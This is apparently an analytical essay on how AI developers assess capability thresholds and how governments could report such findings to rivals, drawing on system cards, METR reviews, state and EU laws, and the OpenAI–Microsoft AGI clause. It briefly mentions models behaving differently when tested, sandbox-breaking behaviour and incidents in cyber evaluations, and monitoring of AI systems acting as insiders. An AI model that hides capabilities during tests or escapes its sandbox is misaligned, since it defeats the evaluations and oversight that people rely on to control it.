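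A proxy may cover only part of the danger. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that it can find flaws, but weaker evidence that it could break into a defended network, where an attacker also has to exploit the flaw and escape notice.

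A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get a model's best performance. They may switch off its safeguards, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5 in the vulnerability test, or give it better tools, more attempts and more computing time. Too little elicitation can lead to the false conclusion that a model is below a level it has reached. Outside testers often have little time for elicitation. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release, with ten business days of access, whereas a thief with a copy of the model could take as long as necessary. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

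Cut-offs work best for ruling a level out. If a model fails a task that is clearly easier than making a weapon, the developer can be fairly confident that it would not help much with the weapon. Passing proves little, because the model may still fail at the hard parts. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and the developer must devise harder ones or rely more on judgement. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.2, but wanted to know what higher score would have changed it.

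Developers also compare a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Such comparisons save a lot of work when a company releases a model every few weeks, but small differences between successive models add up. If each model were 10% better than the last, the eighth successor would be more than twice as good as the original.

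Experts have to decide what the evidence means as a whole, and a review METR published in May 2026 shows how weak their argument can be. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through such research, relying partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

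METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report, but it accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal research tests. A foreign government with only the published report would have had little reason to believe the conclusion, even though it was probably correct.

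A developer can also change its assessment for reasons other than a model's test scores. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models acting against their developers' intentions would cause a catastrophe. The rating went from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cyber evaluations.

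The finding then needs approval. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Neither arrangement required anyone outside the company to agree.

The company usually publishes the result in a system card, where it can be hard to tell what an outside tester has confirmed. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that external testing had produced findings on AI research consistent with its own. METR had looked at whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. But METR stated that it had not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary before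 METR approved the final text.

### Ruled out, cannot rule out, reached

Developers can reach three conclusions about a level, although a threshold declaration allows only yes or no. They can rule the level out, find that they cannot rule it out, or find that the model has reached it. If they cannot rule it out, they make a precautionary finding.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model had definitely passed the threshold requiring them. For every earlier model, Anthropic had been able to rule out significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical training, but it could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4. In the same announcement, it ruled out the next threshold up for Opus 4 and the ASL-3 threshold for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day.

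Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that area.

Precaution makes sense when missing a dangerous capability could contribute to an epidemic and wrongly assuming one would mean some unnecessary filters. But once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to pay for the difficult tests that would show whether the model has the capability. In the Opus 5.5 card, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the new model as having CB-1 capabilities, which could mean either that it was taking a precaution or that the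 model had demonstrated the ability.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

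OpenAI thus restricted work on the model on the basis of doubt alone, more than three weeks before it reached a firm finding. A government that had to answer yes or no on 15 August would have struggled, because the model might already have reached the level but OpenAI had not yet established that it had.

### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Some thresholds are even harder to judge because no single test can settle them. One example is the part of Anthropic's AI research threshold that concerns a doubling of progress with help from automated research. Anthropic's answer on that part changed from no to yes over seven weeks in autumn 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing that Anthropic filed during that time.

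| Date in 2026 | Document | Subject | Position on doubled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | System card for Opus 5.5 | The model and Anthropic's internal measures | No sustained doubling due to AI |
| 26 October | First prospectus | Anthropic | It might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's report | Anthropic | Progress 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 |
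| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic | Met, on expectations of future models |

Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. Analysts plot the scores by date and compare the slope of the line before and after a break. If scores rose 10 points a year before the break and 19 after it, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

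The ratio depends heavily on where the analysts put the break. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic decided that AI had not caused the acceleration. It had interviewed the staff behind the gains it could identify, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the interviews were its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

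Anthropic also supported its April finding by arguing that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity did not mean fourfold progress, and that early claims of large AI contributions had not held up when it investigated them. It acknowledged that the measure was backward-looking and could not show what Mythos Preview itself would do for research.

By August the estimates were close to the threshold. In a risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had also seen the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, Zinner reports. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration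 that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The prospectus soon contained a similar admission. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it amended the prospectus to add that this had already occurred. The amendment also updated the company's finances, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reported it as news about third-quarter results.

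METR made its 5 November estimate after about eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The estimate's 95% confidence interval, the range of factors reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that such answers can show little.

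Adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models make this explanation untenable.

Four days later, in the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic gave its own estimate of the factor as 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz notes that the factor was 2 or more in 32 of the 100 fits its analysts ran. Anthropic also dropped its earlier explanation of a one-time jump and accepted that a change of slope fitted the scores better. Even so, it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold.

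The next day Anthropic filed the second amendment for its share offering. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the offering is for up to $64.4 billion. In the amendment, Anthropic now stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The scaling policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling.

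Zinner sees a good reason to count expectations. The research behind faster progress has already taken place by the time test scores show it, so a company that waited for the scores might act too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. By 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A week earlier, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress and the company's position under its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

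### How likely it is that progress had doubled

METR's central estimate is slightly below 2, but its interval extends well above 2. A rough calculation of the probability that the true factor exceeds 2 assumes that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve. This assumption is common for ratios, which can't be negative and often have more room for error upwards than downwards.

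The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030. If these mark the ends of the middle 95% of a bell curve, which is 3.92 standard deviations wide, one standard deviation is (1.030 − 0.405) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.159. If the curve is centred on METR's estimate of 1.9, whose logarithm is 0.642, a factor of 2, whose logarithm is 0.693, is 0.32 standard deviations above the centre. About 37% of the curve lies above that point.

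However, the midpoint of the interval on this scale is the square root of 1.5 × 2.8, or 2.05, not 1.9. Centring the curve there puts a factor of 2 slightly below the middle and raises the chance of exceeding it to about 56%. So the same published interval can make a doubling look either somewhat unlikely or slightly more likely than not.

Anthropic's figures can partly test which centre works better. For its interval of 1.62 to 2.28, the same method gives a 24% chance of exceeding 2 when centred on 1.88, and 32% when centred on the midpoint. The second result matches the 32 fits out of 100, which slightly favours the midpoint, but METR may have calculated its interval differently. Mowshowitz also cites a wider range from METR of about 1.3 to 3, which would put the chance at just under half. All these percentages are approximate, because a confidence interval does not strictly show how probable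 each value is.

They also describe total acceleration, only part of which is due to AI. METR attributed a majority of it to AI but did not publish an exact share. If AI accounted for 60% of the extra progress, a total factor of 1.9 would mean that AI alone made progress 1.54 times as fast (1 + 0.6 × 0.9). For AI alone to double the rate of progress, the total factor would have to be about 2.67, and the chance of that on the same two curves is only about 2% or 5%.

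It therefore matters which doubling Anthropic means. Its policy requires that progress as a whole doubles and that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which sounds like a stricter test. METR's estimate was close to the threshold under the policy's test, but probably well short of it under the stricter one.

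The factor also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, when AI may already have been helping a little. If it was, progress without AI would have been slower, and the factor would be higher than 1.9. But the policy's other baseline, the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, could make the factor lower. The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely. METR saw no significant bottlenecks in the coming year, though The Indian Express quotes it as saying that it was not confident in that assessment.

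Even METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence. Mowshowitz records that Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

### One model or a whole developer

Zinner points out that Anthropic's findings of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. Mowshowitz accepts the second finding but rejects the first. He argues that, with an estimate of 1.88 and almost a third of the fits at 2 or more, Anthropic could not rule out that Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold and should have treated it as if it had.

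Mowshowitz is right that these figures do not rule out a doubling, but they describe a trend across many models and so cannot show how much Mythos 5.2 contributed. His stronger point is about the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. In November 2026 it was again uncertain, but its finding was "not met".

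One possible explanation is that the two thresholds call for different kinds of safeguard. If a model can help make a weapon, anyone who steals the model file gets that ability. A developer can respond by adding filters to the model and protecting the file better. Doubled progress, however, depends on an organisation's staff, chips, unpublished methods and all its models. If Anthropic deleted Mythos 5.2, its researchers could carry on with other models, and a customer who licensed Mythos 5.2 would not automatically do research at Anthropic's pace.

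Anthropic's plans for the threshold therefore cover the whole company. Zinner describes an "eyes on everything" programme, under which Anthropic would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. A year earlier, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had proposed judging the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity", instead of one model at a time.

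A company can also more easily influence a finding about one released model. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mowshowitz calls it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose to stay below a doubling. The difference is weak evidence for that, since developers change models before release for many reasons. But a company that deliberately weakened a model could truthfully report that its released version was below the threshold while its researchers kept using the stronger one.

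A threshold declaration that covers only models would leave a similar gap. On 10 November, the US could have stated that no covered system had met Anthropic's threshold without contradicting the Mythos 5.2 card from the day before. Covering models in internal use and in training would have helped, but a list of covered systems can't include models that a company hasn't begun to train. In the same amendment, Anthropic removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it did not name a model that did. To report Anthropic's finding accurately, a government would have had to name the developer as well as its models and state that the "yes" was based on a forecast.

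## How a company's finding becomes a government's statement, and the pressures on it

Triolo's condition for an incident channel is that each government first require its major AI companies to report. The same condition applies to capability findings. He also told VOA that incident notices would likely need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators.

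With such duties in place, a finding would pass from the testers to the company's executives, then to a government agency, and then to the minister who signs the declaration. Each may have reasons to prefer a particular answer.

### What companies have to report

In the European Union, the process starts with the computing power used to train a model. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once a general-purpose model meets the main criterion for "systemic risk", or once it becomes known that the model will. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training.

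The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the model keeps the label if the Commission finds the argument too weak. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it, and it must publish a list of all models with systemic risk. A model above the line therefore counts as risky until its developer shows otherwise, whereas a threshold declaration usually treats a level as "not reached" until someone finds otherwise. But the label depends mostly on how much computing went into a model, and the list covers American and Chinese models sold in Europe as well as European ones.

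California asks about risk more directly. Its law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can do this in a system card, so for released models the law mostly requires what the leading companies already did.

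Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models it uses internally.

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. Their laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois will phase in some duties a year later, including an annual independent audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

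Under Chinese measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The assessment deals largely with what the service may tell its users. The measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers a report | What the government learns | When |
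|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Meeting the systemic-risk criterion | That the model meets it | Within two weeks |
| California | Release | Summaries of risk assessments, which the public can also read | At or before release |
| California | Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets |
| New York, from 2027 | Release or internal use | Much the same as California | Much the same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule |
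| Illinois, phased in from 2027 | Release or internal use | Much the same, plus audit findings | Regular summaries and a yearly audit |
| China | Offering a public service that can influence opinion | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | Around launch |

None of these laws requires a company to report against a level two governments have agreed on. California's law comes closest, but under it each developer reports against thresholds it wrote itself.

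The American reports also go to state governments, while negotiating with Beijing falls to the federal government. California's law gives no clear route for passing a capability finding to Washington. It lets the emergency office and the state's attorney general send the federal government incident reports and whistleblower reports, but that provision does not mention the summaries on internal use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the regulator share internal-use summaries as well as incident reports with other government bodies.

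As of June 2026, the federal government was the only American government that could declare that a threshold had been crossed, and it relied mostly on developers choosing to show it their models. CSIS reports that an executive order that month created only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, had separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

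At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that before training a model, a company should share the capability level it expects the model to reach, the computing power it expects to use, the training dates and a description of the data. A government could then check these figures against one another. For example, officials could ask why a company expected no new abilities from a model if it planned to use ten times as much computing power as for its last one.

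Such a forecast would give a government time to prepare its declaration. It would also help with findings like Anthropic's in November, which depended on future models. Belfield concedes that companies may regard expected capabilities as commercially sensitive, but notes that they already have the information, so reporting it would not be much of a burden.

### Models the reports can miss

Models used only inside a company are the largest civilian gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, not those used for research or development before that. A company could therefore use a model to speed up its own research for months without having to tell the Commission what the model can do.

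California's law covers internal use, but only where it leads to an assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Doubling the pace of AI research is not on that list, so a developer that found its models had done this would not clearly owe California a report, although a rival government might consider the finding the most important of all.

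Findings about military models are even harder to obtain. The EU's Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The laws of California and New York exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and California's also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A government that wanted to include military models in its declaration would have to get the findings from its own armed forces.

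Reporting duties also depend on location. The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If an American company trained a model in a third country and used it only there, New York's regulator would not be entitled to a report. Neither would the Commission, if the company kept the model off the European market. The host country might have no reporting law.

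A fixed computing threshold can also miss a small but capable model. CSIS, using estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and about fifteen between that and the EU's lower threshold. The count probably misses newer models, since developers often do not disclose how much computing they used. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The EU can directly designate a model that falls below its threshold. California's legislators considered a weaker version of that power for SB 53 but dropped it.

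Even a model that the law covers may take months to appear in a declaration. Suppose a developer sends California its quarterly summary on 1 April and finds in tests the next day that an internal model has reached Level B. Suppose also that Washington has promised its rival notice within 14 days of learning of a change. If California informs Washington on 1 July, when the next summary is due, the notice could arrive as late as 15 July, 104 days after the test, without anyone missing a deadline.

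Incident reports are due sooner, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois (for Illinois, see Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). But a finding that a model could help make a weapon is not an incident under these laws. To give prompt notice of a crossing, a government would need to separately require developers to report a changed finding within days.

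### Who gains from each answer

A developer usually saves money and time by concluding that its model has not reached a named level, because it doesn't have to pay for new safeguards or wait for engineers to build them. Regulators and journalists also have less to ask about.

The penalties for a misleading answer are small by comparison. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. New York can fine up to $3 million for later violations, which is a little over two days' revenue for a company just above that threshold. California's ban on misleading statements also exempts any statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect most honest mistakes, probably including some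 that benefit the company.

Employees may be a stronger check. California protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. This gives a tester whose finding was ignored a legally protected way to report it to the federal government. CSIS regrets that New York's legislators removed similar protections from their bill.

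A developer also has to consider what the government might do if it reports that its model has crossed a level. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release. On 12 June the federal government blocked access to Mythos and Fable for people who were not US citizens. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they may lose foreign customers if they show the government a very capable model.

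But "reached" can also be good for business, because investors and customers can take it as a sign that the company has one of the strongest models in the world. In the prospectus for a share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its AI research threshold, which could attract buyers as well as worry regulators. "Reached, but safe" is even better for the company, which gets credit for both its model and its care, but it is also the hardest answer to check.

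The agency that receives the finding has its own reasons to accept a company's conclusion that no level has been crossed. If the company gives it access to models voluntarily, officials who challenge such conclusions too often may get less information from the company next time. Reporting a crossing also creates immediate work for an official's superiors, while an official who accepts a doubtful "no" may never have to explain it.

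Declaring a level "not reached" helps the minister avoid alarm at home and demands for inspection from abroad. Declaring it "reached" may bring prestige, attract investment or deter an opponent. Which of these matters most may depend on whether the country is ahead in AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, judges that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The leader has some reason to say "not reached", because announcing success would show its rival that the level is attainable and might spur it on. The country behind has some reason to say "reached" to avoid confirming that it is behind. In the same kind of declaration, the leader could therefore be tempted to understate its capabilities and the other country to overstate them.

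### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Declaring a level can itself create a legal problem. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

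OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had intended the requirement for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The complaint alone does not establish a violation, and only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. But the law does cover this kind of allegation, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. The good-faith exemption applies to misleading statements and does not mention failure to follow a framework.

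OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do once a model reached High, but neither disputed the level itself. If OpenAI had found GPT-5.3-Codex to be just below High, the Midas Project would have had no such complaint. A law that holds companies to their own promises is valuable, but it gives them a reason to write loose promises and to avoid findings that trigger them. An agreement between governments would have the same effect if it imposed duties only on states that declared a level crossed.

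### When a declaration was worth money to OpenAI

For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which one partner's declaration could end some of the other's rights. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its technology to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

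That definition may do for a mission statement, but it was hard to use in a contract because it didn't specify what counts as "most" work or who measures it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a 2023 agreement between the two companies that OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This threshold was specific, but it measured earning power. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still earn little because competitors offered the same thing cheaply. The test also required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could in principle have claimed to meet it before earning them.

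In October 2025 the companies changed who decided. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would still declare AGI but that an independent expert panel would now verify the declaration. Several things depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
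- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, would last until AGI.

Microsoft did not explain why the companies had added the panel, but the terms suggest that neither may have wanted to leave the decision to the other, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. To take invented figures, if a company with $30 billion in annual revenue owed its partner a fifth of it, making the declaration a year earlier could save the company $6 billion.

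The companies also reduced what the declaration could change. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which are easier to measure than general intelligence.

The panel clause lasted six months. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, new terms made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive through 2032 and set OpenAI's payments to continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the clause no longer applied. The Decoder also reports that both companies praised the new terms as clearer and more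 predictable.

The companies had many reasons to renegotiate, so the clause did not necessarily fail because nobody could verify AGI. But even with a signed contract, access to courts and a long working relationship, they first added a referee and then replaced the declaration with dates. Rival governments would have much less to rely on. It might be better for them to keep the immediate consequences of a declaration small, such as a consultation within a month, so that neither side has much to gain from a wrong answer.

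### Shading the answer without lying

A government or company that wants a "no" rarely has to invent one. It can choose what to test, when and against what.

The simplest way to avoid a finding is to choose convenient systems to cover. Under California's law, a developer publishes its assessments when it makes a model available to others, so its public record can be "not reached" while it uses a stronger model internally. The stronger early version of Mythos 5.2 is the nearest documented case, though the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to avoid a finding.

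Weak elicitation is harder to detect, because a deliberately easy test leaves much the same record as a hurried one. METR's time with Opus 5.5 was limited to ten business days, and METR disclosed this. A government could report a similarly short test as "based on tests that developers completed by 15 February", and its rival would not learn how hard the testers had tried.

Delay can be just as useful, and the law allows some of it. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for doubled progress came 118 days after the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. The evidence was borderline throughout, so honest doubt could explain the whole gap. But a company or ministry that wanted time could keep asking for more tests and describe the matter as under review. New York's law limits this a little by requiring the regulator's consent to an unusual reporting schedule, while California's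 lets the developer set the schedule.

A company can change what a threshold means while keeping its name. The reported $100 billion test for AGI is a clear example, because the contract defined AGI by profits while OpenAI's charter still defined it by outperforming humans. "We have not reached AGI" could then have been true under the contract and false under the charter, or the reverse. Anthropic's changes to its research threshold had a similar but smaller effect. Neither case proves an intention to mislead, and an outsider can usually detect the change by comparing the two texts if both are public.

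Finally, a favourable baseline can make a dangerous ability look ordinary. Meta's "uniquely enable" wording could have this effect if a rival's chatbot gave similar help. California's law partly addresses this problem. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only from sources other than foundation models, the broad type of AI model behind today's chatbots. A company can therefore point to a textbook but not to another company's chatbot. Governments could add the same rule to a threshold declaration in a single sentence.

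### Developers that declared early

Despite these pressures, several developers have reported crossings before they had to. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google added that a revision within the next few months might reach the Critical Capability Level itself, and that the company had sped up its work on mitigations. Anthropic and OpenAI went further with their precautionary findings in 2025 and 2026.

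These cases are good evidence that developers do not automatically answer "no." They are weaker evidence that developers will accept heavy losses, since the losses were often modest. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its new safeguards on the day it announced them, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent despite rating it High. Astra and Mythos are better examples of accepting losses, because OpenAI paused some work on Astra before settling its level, and Anthropic held Mythos back from general release. The sample may also be skewed, because outsiders can count only the companies that announced a crossing, not any that found one and kept quiet.

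Newman and colleagues don't find the early warnings very reassuring. They object that Google alone decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They point out that food and drug regulators do not let manufacturers be the only judges of safety. A cautious decision this year does not bind the same executives next year, when the market may be tighter.

For released models, a government would have some of the same reasons to declare early. Thousands of outside users will test such a model within days, so a false "no" could soon embarrass the minister who signed it. The developer may also have published a system card, and a government that contradicted its own company would have to explain why.

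Most of these reasons disappear for secret models. No customer will discover what a military model can do, and staff who reveal it may go to prison. No court can fine a government for misleading a rival. A company that declares a crossing can add safeguards and carry on selling, but a government can't be sure how much its declaration will hurt it, because the rival might respond by asking for talks or by doubling its military AI budget.

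One reason to declare early applies to governments but not to companies. A state may fear that a rival will learn of its dangerous capability anyway, through spying or a leak, and assume the worst about why it was hidden. Announcing the capability first, with an account of the safeguards, could be less risky. But the state would have to believe that concealment would probably fail, which is more likely for a commercial model with hundreds of engineers than for a small programme inside a defence ministry.

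## What a yes or a no tells another government

A government that is told "no" will already have its own estimate of whether the other state has reached the level. How much the answer should change that estimate depends on how often a state that has not reached the level would say "no" and how often a state that has reached it would say the same.

### How much a "no" should change the estimate

Bayes' rule combines those rates with the estimate the government started from. In words, the chance that a state has reached the level, once it has answered "no", is the share of all "no" answers that would come from states that have reached it. In symbols, with R for "reached" and N for "not reached":

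P(R | no) = P(no | R) × P(R) ÷ [P(no | R) × P(R) + P(no | N) × P(N)]

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is above the level. Suppose also that a state below the level would say "no" 98% of the time and mistakenly say "yes" the other 2%. Out of 200 such states, 100 would be above the level and 100 below. If those above it said "no" 10% of the time, the rival would hear 98 true "no" answers and 10 false ones, so a "no" would lower its estimate to 10 in 108, or about 9%. If they said "no" 80% of the time, it would hear 98 true answers and 80 false ones, and its estimate would fall only to about 45%.

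The declaration is worded the same in both cases, so the rival has to judge the false-no rate from what it knows of the other state, which may not be much. If it thinks the 10% and 80% rates are equally likely, it should use their average, 45%, and a "no" would leave it about 31% sure that the state had reached the level. The result also depends on the rival's starting estimate. A rival that was 90% sure beforehand would still be 48% sure after a "no" from a state with the 10% rate.

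A "yes" is more robust. At the 80% rate, the rival would hear 20 true "yes" answers and 2 false ones, so it could still be 91% confident in a "yes". But if states below the level boasted by saying "yes" 20% of the time, states above and below it would give each answer equally often, and neither answer would move the rival from 50%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral.

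A second "no" from the same government is weaker evidence than the first because the same failure can produce both. A ministry that hid a crossing in March will probably hide it in September, and a laboratory that missed an ability with one set of tests may miss it again with the same set. Two independent answers at the 10% rate would bring the estimate down to about 1%, but a repeated answer will probably lower it less.

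### Why a rough answer can be believed when an exact one is not

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different response from the one the receiver would choose. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which band the truth lies in.

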